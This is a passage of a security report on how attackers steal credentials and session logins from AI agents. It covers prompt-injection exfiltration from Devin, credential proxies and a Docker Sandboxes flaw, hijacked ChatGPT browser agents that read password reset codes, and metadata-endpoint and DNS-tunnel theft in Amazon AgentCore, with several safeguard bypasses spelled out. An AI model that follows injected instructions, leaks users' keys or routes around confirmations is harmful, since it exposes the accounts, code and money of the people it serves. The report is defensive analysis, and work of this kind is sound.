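In 2025 attackers published malicious packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. According to Docker, the packages' script searched for .env files, private SSH keys, cloud settings, and npm and GitHub tokens. If it found an AI coding agent installed on the computer, it had the agent do the search.

### Five routes out of Devin

Johann Rehberger, who hijacked Anthropic's demonstration in 2024, attacked Devin in 2025. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), a set of conference slides, lists five routes by which Devin could leak secrets. The explanations below are based on how such tools usually work.

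| Route | How a secret gets out | Would an allowlist on the machine's network stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | A command sends the secret to the attacker's server | Yes, unless the attacker can receive data at a permitted site |
| Browser | The agent opens a web address that contains the secret | Yes, with the same exception |
| Image in a reply | The user's computer fetches an image whose address contains the secret | No, because the request comes from the user's computer |
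| Connected services | The agent puts the secret in a message on a linked service, such as a team chat | Probably not, because the agent needs that service for its work |
| Exposed port | The agent publishes part of its machine on the internet, and the attacker collects the secret | Probably not, because the attacker connects inwards |

The slides cover the exposed port in most detail. Rehberger used a web page to ask Devin, supposedly for debugging, to start a small web server sharing the contents of its home folder and then open a second page. Instructions there had Devin use its own port tool to expose the server to the internet and send the resulting private address to the attacker. Devin often refused when one page held all the instructions, but the attack worked consistently when they were split across two, perhaps because each step on its own resembles normal development work.

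The attack also exposes a weakness in telling a model not to reveal secrets. Rehberger captioned his slide on Devin's system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) "Pretty Please, Don't Leak My Keys". An agent can publish its whole home folder without reading or repeating any key in it, so it might not recognise that it is breaking such a rule.

Rehberger does not list the secrets on his test machine or report using any of them. The slides give the dates when he reported flaws in Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer, two other coding agents he attacked, and when the vendors fixed them. They give no such dates for Devin, so it is unconfirmed how Cognition responded or whether it has closed any of the five routes.

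### Why a perfect VM does not help

A VM limits what programs inside it can do to the host, but an API key is a short piece of text that can leave through any channel that carries text, without a hypervisor bug. The service that accepts the key usually doesn't check which machine sent it, so a thief can use it from their own computer, even after the owner has deleted the VM. The thief can do anything the key permits for as long as it works.

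Daytona (2026), an advisory from a company that runs sandboxes for agents, describes how a credential belonging to the account that launched a sandbox could end up inside it. Anyone who stole the credential could reach the organisation's other sandboxes, read and write files, and make any call to Daytona's service that the account could make. Daytona says these calls would have looked like ordinary activity in its logs. The company fixed the problem within five hours of the report by having a proxy remove the credential before requests reached the sandbox.

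Attackers also use stolen keys quickly. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who planted decoy keys in 300 container images on public registries. The Amazon cloud keys were used in over 140,000 calls from more than 5,000 internet addresses. In the first round, the median time from publication to first use was 51 seconds, and every cloud key had been used within 15 minutes. Those bots had to find the keys first, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent already knows where the key came from.

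Some secrets work only from one place, so an attacker who steals one has to use it from the hijacked machine. Rehberger reported his 2024 attack to Anthropic, which closed the report because its disclaimer already warned of the risk. His slide on that exchange mentions a suggestion to accept API keys only from listed internet addresses. Claude Managed Agents applies the same idea to the token it gives each container for outbound traffic. When Pluto Security examined the service in April 2026 and tried one container's token from another, the proxy refused it.

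### Two keys and the same theft

Suppose a firm keeps its code in 40 repositories, and an agent is working on one of them. A prompt injection hijacks the agent at 10:00, and the attacker has its key by 10:05. If the key gives access only to that repository and expires at 10:30, an hour after the firm created it, the attacker can use it for about 25 minutes. If the key gives access to everything in the organisation and never expires, the attacker can use it for the 30 days the firm takes to discover the theft.

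| | One repository, one hour | Whole organisation, no expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Code the thief can copy | 1 repository | 40 repositories |
| Code the thief can alter, if the key allows writing | 1 repository | 40 repositories |
| Time left to use the key | 25 minutes | 30 days |
| Value to someone who buys the key a week later | None | As much as on the first day |
| What the firm must check afterwards | 25 minutes of changes in one repository | A month of changes in 40, plus every program that used the key |

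In the first few minutes after a theft, the key's narrow scope limits the damage more than its short life does. Copying a repository usually takes less than 25 minutes, so a thief can usually copy the one the key opens before the key expires. The short life protects against later use. In the Stony Brook experiment, bots tested the decoy OpenAI keys soon after publication and then did not use them for weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which used over 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. A key that lasted an hour would have expired long before those requests. The researchers speculate that thieves resell keys they have checked.

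In the second round of the same experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and no bot used those keys to consume tokens.

Both limits also matter after a large theft. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* reports, citing research by the firm CloudSEK, that one attacker took more than 50,000 secrets from at least 19,000 machines between 9 and 19 November 2026 through a flaw in web software. He checked which AI keys still worked and what they permitted, and used stolen Claude Code logins at their owners' expense. Repairing the software did not protect owners whose keys had already been stolen, because each key worked until it expired or its owner revoked it.

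Neither limit undoes what the thief did while the key worked. A firm cannot recall copied code, and a hidden change to the one repository the key opens stays there until somebody finds it. If customers automatically install software from that repository, a key that can change only it could do more harm than one that can read many repositories but change none.

Short-lived, narrow keys are also hard to set up. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls a plain API token the simplest method and the least secure, and notes that making tokens expire and replacing them takes work. Alternatively, the sandbox can exchange an identity token, which proves which task is running, for a very short-lived access token. The platform can cancel the identity token when the task ends. However, many services do not accept identity tokens, so the platform may have to build the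 exchange itself. Cloud providers issue temporary credentials to their own machines, but this has its own problems. Cloudflare recommends using a proxy, and it sells one.

### How the proxy adds the key

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a micro-VM and keeps the keys on the host. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the arrangement, which works in these steps:

1. The developer stores a key on the host, normally in the operating system's own password store.
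2. Inside the micro-VM, the agent sees only a placeholder, such as the text "proxy-managed".
3. The agent sends a request to a service, and a proxy on the host intercepts it.
4. The proxy compares the destination with the services that the agent's configuration declares. For Anthropic's service, for example, the destination could be api.anthropic.com.
5. If they match, the proxy looks up the real key, writes it over the header that identifies the sender, and forwards the request.
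6. The service's answer goes back to the agent, which never had the key.

An attacker who copies everything in the micro-VM gets the placeholder, which no service accepts, unless a real credential has entered the micro-VM. This can happen if an agent's configuration opts out of masking the tokens it receives when the user signs in, or if the user signs in from inside the sandbox with some third-party agents. A developer can also type a key into the sandbox by hand, which Docker advises against.

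*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose proxy also removes the real key from the replies it can read, in case a service sends the key back. The sandbox never copies .env files or SSH keys from the developer's project into the VM, so the agent cannot find them there. The software is at an early stage, and Ghosh ran the tests himself.

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic also hosts the agent's container. According to Pluto Security, the developer puts the secret in a vault, a store that accepts secrets and never returns them, and specifies that vault when starting a session. When Claude calls an MCP server (a program that connects a model to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard), a proxy outside the container matches the server's address to an entry in the vault and adds the token to the request. Claude cannot list the vault's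 contents.

The two proxies probably differ in who can use the key. Docker's proxy attaches the key to any request that a program in the micro-VM sends to the right address, even if an attacker has just installed that program. If Anthropic's vault serves only MCP calls, as Pluto Security's account implies, an attacker with a shell in the container would still have to get Claude to make the call. Those calls also require human approval by default.

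Pluto Security called the vault the platform's strongest security property but found the other defaults permissive. The built-in tools, including the shell, ran without approval and with unrestricted internet access. Environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt were all readable, so the vault did not protect tokens stored in them. Anyone with an API key for a workspace can also use that workspace's vaults, which makes that key the main one to protect.

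### The approved addresses that Docker did not check

A proxy's safety depends on the rule that decides which addresses receive the key. In Docker Sandboxes, that rule comes partly from a kit, a packaged agent configuration that developers can download from other people, so a kit's author could list their own server. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, the software shows the developer the addresses involved the first time a third-party kit requests a key, and records the ones the developer approves. According to Docker's documentation, it asks again if the kit later requests addresses outside that record.

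Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, found that the software never read the recorded addresses back and checked only that the developer had approved the service by name, such as "anthropic". The proxy then sent the key to whichever addresses the current version of the kit listed. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how, after a developer approves a harmless kit once, a later update can send the real key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw the same day in version 0.55.0.

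The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes Kennedy's test. He approved a kit whose only destination was Anthropic's address, then replaced it with a version that pointed to a test server on his own machine. The next time he created a sandbox, no approval prompt appeared, and the proxy sent the key to the test server in readable form. Deleting the sandbox did not cancel the approval. The log recorded an allowed connection but did not mention the key, so a developer reading it later would have had no reason to worry. An updated kit could also add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist without a prompt.

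| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Which versions had the flaw? | 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0, on macOS, Windows and Linux |
| Which services shared the faulty code? | Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI |
| What did Kennedy test? | Anthropic only, with a dummy key |
| Which protections held? | A kit could not pose as a built-in agent, and the approval question still defaulted to "no" |
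| Did anyone use it in an attack? | The Hacker News reported none by 1 December 2026 |
| Did it affect Docker's cloud version? | Not established |

The list of services comes from PCQuest. The cloud version remains an open question because it stores its secrets separately, although Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) describes it as having the same trust model and kits as the local product.

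The attacker here is the kit's author, or someone who has taken over the place where the author publishes it, and the attack involves no prompt injection. A hijacked agent might be able to make the same change if it could write to the folder containing the kit's files, but the published accounts of Kennedy's test do not cover that case.

Kennedy first rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, then lowered it to 8.2 because the developer has to fetch the malicious kit. On a newer version of the same scale, he rates it 6.9 and Docker rates it 5.6. They disagree over whether harm to the account behind the stolen key should count. It does count for the key's owner, whose money and code are in that account. Docker also makes each stored key available to every sandbox on the computer unless the developer limits it to one, so a single bad kit could expose the key that every other agent was using.

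Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy respect the approved addresses. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, the new version checks API keys and sign-in tokens separately and treats an approval that lists no addresses as no approval. Updating does not cancel a key that has already leaked. PCQuest advises users to replace any keys that may have leaked and to check their bills and repositories. Because the log recorded so little, replacing the key seems sensible for anyone who ran a third-party kit during those eleven weeks.

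### Requests that a proxy lets through

Even a proxy that works perfectly attaches the key to harmful requests as readily as to useful ones. If the firm with 40 repositories had kept its organisation-wide key behind a proxy, the attacker could not have copied the key, and the 30 days would have shrunk to the length of the hijacked session. During that session, the attacker could still have reached all 40 repositories unless the proxy had its own narrower rule. GitHub would have received requests with a valid key from the usual machine.

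The attacker may also be able to keep access after the session ends. If the key allows its holder to create more keys, the hijacked agent can create one for the attacker, and deleting the sandbox does not remove it. The thief in CloudSEK's investigation similarly added his own SSH key to the servers he broke into so that he could return.

SSH keys in Docker Sandboxes pose a similar problem. Docker forwards the host's SSH agent, a background program that holds private keys and signs data on request, into the micro-VM. Programs there cannot read or copy the keys, but they can request signatures. A hijacked agent could therefore sign a malicious code change with the developer's key.

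Ghosh says explicitly that Tracekit Box controls which services the agent can contact but does not evaluate what the agent sends them. Some permitted services also fetch things for callers, and they can pass the firm's data to other destinations.

A proxy can apply narrower rules than the service itself offers. Cloudflare's *動的でID認識型のセキュアなサンドボックス認証* (2026), the Japanese version of its post, includes a rule that refuses and logs any request that does more than fetch data. This rule would have stopped the hijacked agent in the firm's example from changing code through the usual web interface, but also from submitting its legitimate work that way. The agent could still have read the private repositories, and a request that only fetches data can carry stolen text in its address. The firm would need a second rule limiting the agent to one repository, the same limit the narrow key had from the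 start.

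## Logged-in accounts on hosted desktops: ChatGPT agent and cloud PCs for agents

A credential proxy suits programs that send a key with every request. A shop's website usually identifies a customer by a session cookie in the browser, so a user who wants an agent to order there logs in through the agent's browser, and the cookie stays in it. If that browser runs on a provider's server, a hijacked agent cannot reach the user's computer, but it can use the accounts the user has logged in to in that browser.

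### What a session cookie gets past

When a user logs in, a website checks the password and, on accounts that use one, a second factor such as a code from the user's phone. It then opens a session and gives the browser a cookie with a long random value that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the site looks up the session instead of asking for the password again. Both checks are finished before the agent starts work. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor.

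The website sets how long the cookie works. Banks often end a session after a few idle minutes, while shops and webmail may keep one for weeks or months. Many sites ask for the current password before changing it, so an attacker with only a cookie can use an account but may not be able to lock the owner out. Some sites tie a session to one device, but this doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which uses the cookie in the browser where the site expects it.

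### How ChatGPT agent got its logins

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model with a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. The browser came from Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that Rehberger hijacked to steal a user's data (Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT Operator*). *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the online catalogue AI Agent Index, confirms that ChatGPT agent worked on a hosted virtual computer, not the user's own machine.

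At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets, such as official statistics. An attacker would have struggled to connect from it to a command-and-control server, as Rehberger did from Anthropic's container. The browser gave attackers more opportunity because it could visit most websites and held the logins.

When a task needed a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take control of the remote browser. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the system took no screenshots while the user typed, which helped keep the password from the model. The agent then continued in the logged-in account once the user handed back control. Cookies stayed for later tasks, as in an ordinary browser. OpenAI did not say how long they lasted, so each probably remained until its website expired it or the user signed out and cleared it.

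ChatGPT kept the agent's browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI then erased them from its systems within 90 days. A screenshot of a mailbox could therefore remain stored after the login session had ended.

Two safeguards depended on the user. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before it changed something in the outside world, for instance by completing a purchase or sending an email. In a sensitive account such as a mailbox or a bank, "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The system card gives these test results:

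| What OpenAI tested | How often the agent did the right thing |
|---|---|
| Asking before a financial transaction or a change of permissions | 100.0% |
| Asking before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |
| Asking before any action that called for it | 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% |
| Refusing to leak data already in the conversation | 78% |
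| Refusing to fetch sensitive data and then leak it | 67% |

The 67% score matters most for logged-in accounts, because an attacker who wants something from a mailbox has to make the agent retrieve it. The version of Operator that used OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75% on the same test. Both figures cover the model alone, without OpenAI's monitors and filters, so the full product should have done better. OpenAI presents confirmations as a safeguard against the agent's own mistakes, and the near-perfect confirmation scores do not measure how often the agent would have asked while following an attacker's text.

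### ChatGPT Work since July 2026

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, introduced on 9 July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT Work has a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and cannot see the user's tabs or saved passwords. The browser could not log in to websites for its first weeks. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that it could open LinkedIn but had to stop when the site asked for a login.

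On 25 August, OpenAI added logins for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a sign-in form that sends the username and password straight to the remote browser, so the model does not see them and ChatGPT does not store them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The session persists for later tasks "until it expires" or the user clears the data for that site or all sites.

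The form protects the password better than the old takeover did, but the cookie is as useful to a hijacked agent as before. The user is also less likely to be watching, because ChatGPT Work continues after the user closes the computer. It pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation, but a hijacked agent that avoids those pauses could work unwatched for some time.

On 29 September, OpenAI also began offering some subscribers "dots", always-on agents that each have a cloud computer. An agent that keeps working between conversations reads more text from strangers, and persistent logins are more useful to it.

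### A hijack with three accounts open

Suppose a user has signed in to her webmail, her calendar and a shop in the cloud browser over the past month, and all three sessions are still valid. She asks ChatGPT to find a restaurant for a group dinner on an evening when she is free. A comment on a review site contains a prompt injection, and the agent follows it. OpenAI warned of nearly this case on its help page for ChatGPT agent. In OpenAI's example, a malicious comment makes the agent fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website.

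A password reset code is the most valuable thing the attacker can get. The attacker requests a password reset at another service, such as the user's online file storage, and the service emails her a code. The hijacked agent reads the code and passes it to the attacker, who sets a new password from their own computer and no longer needs the agent to use that account. The attack fails if the service also requires a second factor for resets, or if the code expires before the agent finds it.

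| Account | What the attacker can do through the agent | What should interrupt it | What remains after she clears the cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read and search all messages, collect reset codes, write to her contacts | Confirmation before sending, but not before reading | Copied mail, accounts taken over by reset, any forwarding rule the agent added |
| Calendar | Read appointments, guests and meeting links, change entries | Possibly a confirmation before changes | Copied entries and altered appointments |
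| Shop | Read orders and addresses, add a delivery address, fill the cart | Confirmation before payment | The added address |

By default, ChatGPT also asks the user before it opens a new website, which makes it harder for the agent to send the code to a site she has never heard of. An attacker could instead try to collect the code through a site she has already approved, such as the review site, if it lets visitors post comments.

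A hijacked agent can't reach the files or browser on the user's laptop, or the other devices on her home network, because it doesn't run there. For the same reason, her security software doesn't detect anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports two attacks by the security firm Radware that took data from mailboxes users had connected to ChatGPT. In the earlier one, the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so it couldn't be detected from the user's computer or her employer's network. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Radware got around this by supplying one ready-made address for each letter and digit and having ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed that version in December 2025. Employers had little other evidence of what the agent did, since ChatGPT agent's compliance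 logs recorded conversations but not individual clicks.

A user of a hosted machine also depends on the provider to keep its customers apart. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the security firm Check Point found a flaw in the isolation between the containers in which ChatGPT runs code. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all leave notes in the same internal service for software packages. Check Point used these notes to pass instructions to another account's ChatGPT session and collect mail from the connected Gmail account. The victim's session first had to receive a prompt or shared conversation telling it to check the notes. OpenAI has blocked this attack.

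### Evidence from real accounts

The security firm Zenity tested a similar hijack on Atlas, a browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent. Atlas, which OpenAI scheduled for closure on 9 August 2026, ran on the user's own computer, so its sandboxing differed, but its agent used the same kind of login. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the page directed it to the user's open WhatsApp session, where it sent the same message to every contact. The researchers had told the agent that it was in a test environment with fake users, much as Martin had told Claude that its machine was for security testing.

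In a second experiment, the agent added a delivery address to a logged-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from paying. The researchers then had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did so. The safeguard presumably checked for purchases by the agent itself and did not count a chat message as one. A similar workaround may be possible on any site with an assistant that can act on a customer's account.

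Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the browser agents it tested. It had reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year. The WhatsApp result is still evidence against relying on confirmations, because OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT agent to ask before sending an email, and the need to ask is at least as clear before messaging all of the user's contacts.

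### Cloud PCs from Microsoft and Amazon

ChatGPT's browsers act as the user. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud desktops to firms, and both let the agent sign in as itself.

Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) introduces a service that rents Windows desktops, called Cloud PCs, to agents. Each agent has an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, and administrators assign that identity its own permissions. The agent proves its identity without a password, using tokens that are cryptographically bound to the Cloud PC, so a thief could not simply copy a token and use it on another computer. The agent borrows a Cloud PC from a pool for each task. When the session ends, Microsoft destroys all credentials and tokens on the Cloud PC and resets it to a clean state.

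An attacker who hijacks such an agent can do whatever the firm allowed the agent to do until the session ends, and the reset does not undo what the attacker did.

A person can take control of the Cloud PC during a task to deal with a difficult decision or "provide credentials", and then hand it back. If that person logs in to a website with their own account, the agent continues with their session cookie, so Microsoft's separation of the agent's identity from the user's no longer covers that site. The reset at the end of the task should at least remove the cookie, whereas ChatGPT's cloud browser does not remove cookies when a task ends.

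Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents now lets agents work under existing identities in Active Directory, the account system many firms use for employees, according to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026). The firm's access rules and audit records for employees then apply to the agent too. How much this limits a hijack depends on which identity the firm picks. A claims clerk's account would expose the clerk's files and applications, while an account created for the agent exposes only what the firm gave it access to.

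Firms also choose what an Amazon desktop keeps between sessions. AWS's *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces* describes optional home folders and an option to save application settings from one session and restore them in the next. If those settings include a browser profile, its cookies may be restored too. Operators can watch a session and revoke access while it is running. Each action is recorded only if the firm sets up logging.

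| | ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Windows 365 for Agents | WorkSpaces for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account the agent uses | The user's | The user's | The agent's own | The agent's own, or an existing company identity |
| Where the password goes | Into the remote browser, typed by the user | Into the remote browser through a form; ChatGPT does not store it | The agent has none | Not covered in the setup guide |
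| What stays after a task | Cookies | Cookies, until they expire or the user clears them | Nothing on the machine | Files and settings, if the firm turns this on |
| What the vendor warns of | Prompt injection, with the reset-code example | Prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions | No mention of prompt injection in the security overview | No mention of prompt injection in the setup guide |

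In the last row, OpenAI's warnings are the most direct, even though its products leave the user's own accounts open to the agent. Microsoft's design limits the damage better, but in its overview Microsoft tells firms to "assume breach" without explaining that a web page can cause one.

### What separate accounts, logged-out browsing and per-site sessions remove

Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Users and firms can still decide which accounts the agent is logged in to when an attack succeeds.

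**Logged-out browsing** reduces the blast radius the most. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a mode in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and could not access the user's online accounts without specific approval. In the dinner example, the hijacked agent could have done little more than mislead the user about restaurants. It also could not have checked her calendar, and the LinkedIn complaint shows how soon people run into that limit. Logging out of websites may still leave a mailbox exposed if the user has connected it to ChatGPT as an app, because clearing a website's cookies should not be expected to disconnect the app. OpenAI recommends connected apps over the browser where they can do the task. Someone who logs out of webmail to protect reset codes should also check for a connected mail app.

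**Per-site sessions** use the user's own accounts but keep fewer of them open at once. She signs in to the calendar for the dinner task, leaves her mailbox signed out, and clears the calendar session afterwards. The benefit comes mostly from leaving each account open for less time. If she runs one task a day for 30 days and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hijack, a mailbox that stays logged in has about a 3% chance of being open to an attacker during the month (1 − 0.999^30). If she logs in only for the one task that needs it and then clears the site, the chance is 0.1%. In return, she has to enter her password and code each time, and scheduled tasks that need the account will stop until she signs in. She should also sign out on the website before clearing the cookie, because deleting the cookie does not always end the session on the site's side.

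**Separate agent accounts** let the agent work without the user's identity. The agent gets its own mailbox, a calendar that the user shares with it, and a shop account with no saved card. An attacker who hijacks the agent can read its mail, but that mail holds no reset codes for the user's other accounts. Firms' records also show whether the employee or the agent sent a message. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) describes a case without this separation. Zenity found that one click on a link by a logged-in employee could create a new ChatGPT agent with access to the employee's connected apps. The link's instructions turned approvals off, scheduled the agent to run every hour and had it take orders from the attacker by email. An agent that started with no connected accounts would have had no mailbox to read. OpenAI fixed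 the flaw by 8 June 2026.

Separate accounts are a burden for whoever manages them. Consumer websites rarely offer a restricted second login, and many business services require a separate licence for an agent account. The separation is also easy to undo. If the firm gives the agent full access to an employee's mailbox so that it can answer customers, the attacker can again collect that employee's reset codes, now through the agent's account.

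For a single user, the easiest large improvement is to keep the main mailbox out of the agent's reach and accept having to log in to other accounts now and then. Payments can be limited separately. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a wallet introduced for dots in November 2026. The wallet gives the shop a substitute card number, hides the real one from the agent, and charges the card only after the user approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, which a hijacked agent cannot supply. The agent could still use a card that the shop has on file, so the user would have to delete saved cards for the wallet to make much difference.

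## Cloud credentials from the metadata endpoint: Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter

An agent on a cloud machine can get credentials without anyone logging in, because the provider issues them to any program on the machine that requests them. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running AI agents, works this way. The security companies Sonrai Security, BeyondTrust and Palo Alto Networks examined its Code Interpreter, which runs code that an agent writes. The Code Interpreter has no desktop, but an agent that can run code there has much the same powers as a computer-use agent with a shell on a cloud server.

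### How a machine gets its credentials

Software on a cloud server often needs the provider's other services, such as file storage. To avoid keeping a permanent key on the server, the owner can give the server a cloud role, as the firm in the travel-booking example did. The software then requests temporary credentials for that role from the metadata endpoint, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all place at the same address, 169.254.169.254. The provider's equipment answers, so the request never crosses the internet. The credentials typically expire within hours, and the software requests new ones when they do.

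Amazon's original version of the metadata endpoint gave the credentials to anyone who could make the machine fetch the right page. This led to the best-known theft of this kind, the 2019 Capital One breach. The attacker found a misconfigured firewall server that would fetch addresses for outsiders, had it fetch the credentials, and used them to copy data on about 106 million people from the bank's cloud storage. The technique, server-side request forgery, doesn't require the attacker to run any program on the server.

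Amazon released a second version of the metadata service in November 2019. Under version 2, software must first get a session token with a PUT request, a type normally used for uploads, and then send the token in a header (an extra line of information) with each request for credentials. Google and Microsoft require only a fixed header on every request, "Metadata-Flavor: Google" and "Metadata: true" respectively. An attacker who can choose only the address that a server fetches usually can't add a header or change the type of request. For this reason, Trend Micro says that most request-forgery attacks can't get past version 2.

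Version 2 also sets a hop limit on the reply that carries the token. Each device that forwards the reply lowers a counter that starts at this limit by one, and the reply is discarded when the counter reaches zero. With a limit of one, the token reaches the server but not a container that has its own network on that server, because the server would have to forward the reply to the container.

| Protection | Forged request from outside | Program running directly on the machine | Program in a container with its own network |
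|---|---|---|---|
| Session token (Amazon, version 2) | Stops most | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Fixed header (Google, Microsoft) | Stops most | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Hop limit of one, with version 2 required | Adds little | Does not stop it | Stops it |

A hijacked agent with a shell can send any type of request with any header, just as the machine's legitimate software does. Of these protections, only the hop limit can stop it, and only under three conditions. The owner must require version 2, because the limit applies to the token and version 1 needs no token. The container must not share the host's network, which AIRecon's container did. The owner must also not have raised the limit to two, which people do when software in their containers needs the role.

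### Reading the role's credentials in Sandbox mode

The Code Interpreter runs each session in its own Firecracker micro-VM, and none of the researchers report breaking out of it. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode allows connections to the whole internet. VPC mode connects the micro-VM to a private network the customer controls. Amazon originally described Sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access".

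In 2025, Nigel Sood of Sonrai Security tested Sandbox mode with an interpreter that had a role attached. Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that the interpreter could not reach Sonrai's website or the Amazon service that issues and checks identities, but it could list the customer's files in S3, Amazon's storage service. Sood reasoned that listing the files required the role's credentials, so they had to be available somewhere inside the micro-VM.

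The credentials were at the metadata endpoint. A filter rejected any submitted code that contained the endpoint's address as plain text, so Sood wrote the address in another form and received the credentials. He then used them from his own computer, and Amazon's identity service accepted them. Any permission that was useless inside the micro-VM because Sandbox mode blocked the connection therefore worked outside it.

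Sood had submitted the code himself, from an account allowed to use the interpreter, and received the credentials as ordinary output. An attacker who hijacks an agent through a web page or a file doesn't see that output and needs another way to get the credentials out.

Amazon replied that access to the endpoint was expected behaviour and customers are responsible for giving the role suitable permissions. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can obtain the role's credentials, whatever the network mode.

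### Version 2 arrives at AgentCore

In November 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported that AgentCore's endpoint returned credentials without requiring a session token. Unit 42 did not consider this a vulnerability in itself for the Code Interpreter, because the service is meant to run arbitrary code, which can fetch a token anyway. The missing requirement mattered more for the AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent's own program. A request-forgery flaw in that program could have exposed its role's credentials, much as the firewall's flaw exposed Capital One's.

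On 14 February 2026, Amazon made version 2 the only option for newly deployed agents. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that imposes the same requirement on a runtime. The Code Interpreter and AgentCore's hosted browser accept only version 2 for customers who were new to these services, but accept both versions by default for earlier customers.

The difference between versions 1 and 2 could matter for an agent that has a browser but no shell. Version 1 needs only a plain request, which a browser sends when it opens the endpoint's address, so a hijacked agent might be able to read the credentials off the screen. This is an inference from how version 1 works, and none of the three companies reports testing it. Version 2 makes this harder because it requires a PUT request, and a browser doesn't normally let a web page send one to another address without that address's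 consent.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows that version 2 doesn't fully protect AgentCore's browser either. The researchers controlled the browser and rewrote its outgoing requests through the automation channel that agent programs use. The rewritten requests met version 2's rules, and the credentials appeared on the page. The researchers needed permission in the customer's Amazon account to open the channel, so an attacker who controls only the text of a web page couldn't do this directly.

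### Name lookups that carried data out

Before connecting to a website, a computer looks up the site's numeric address through DNS, the internet's directory of names. If the local DNS server doesn't have the address, the query goes to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and see the names looked up under it. A program can therefore send data to the attacker by looking up a name that contains the data. The attacker's server can reply with numeric addresses that encode commands. The program never connects to the attacker, so blocking connections doesn't stop the exchange.

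Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust found that Sandbox mode allowed such lookups. An attempt to connect to an outside address failed, but the lookup still reached his server (BeyondTrust, 2026). Amazon wanted proof that the channel worked in both directions, so he built a command-and-control system around it. Instructions in a spreadsheet file led the agent to write and run code that looked up names and followed the commands encoded in the replies. This gave McQuade a remote shell inside the supposedly isolated micro-VM. He used the interpreter's role to list two S3 buckets and read invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures from one of them.

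Each DNS lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded output, or about 45 bytes of the original data. A one-megabyte file would take about 22,000 lookups, which a firm that monitors its DNS traffic ought to notice. A set of temporary credentials can be worth far more than the file, but it is probably under two kilobytes and would need fewer than 50 lookups, so its theft is much easier to miss.

Unit 42 found the same channel separately. Its researchers looked up an Amazon name, then google.com, then a name under their own domain that contained a test phrase, and their server recorded the last one. Unit 42 presents this and the missing session token as a complete attack that ends in stolen credentials, but its published test sent only the test phrase, so it demonstrated the parts separately.

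Amazon took seven months to close the channel:

- McQuade reported it on 1 September 2025, and Amazon reproduced it three days later.
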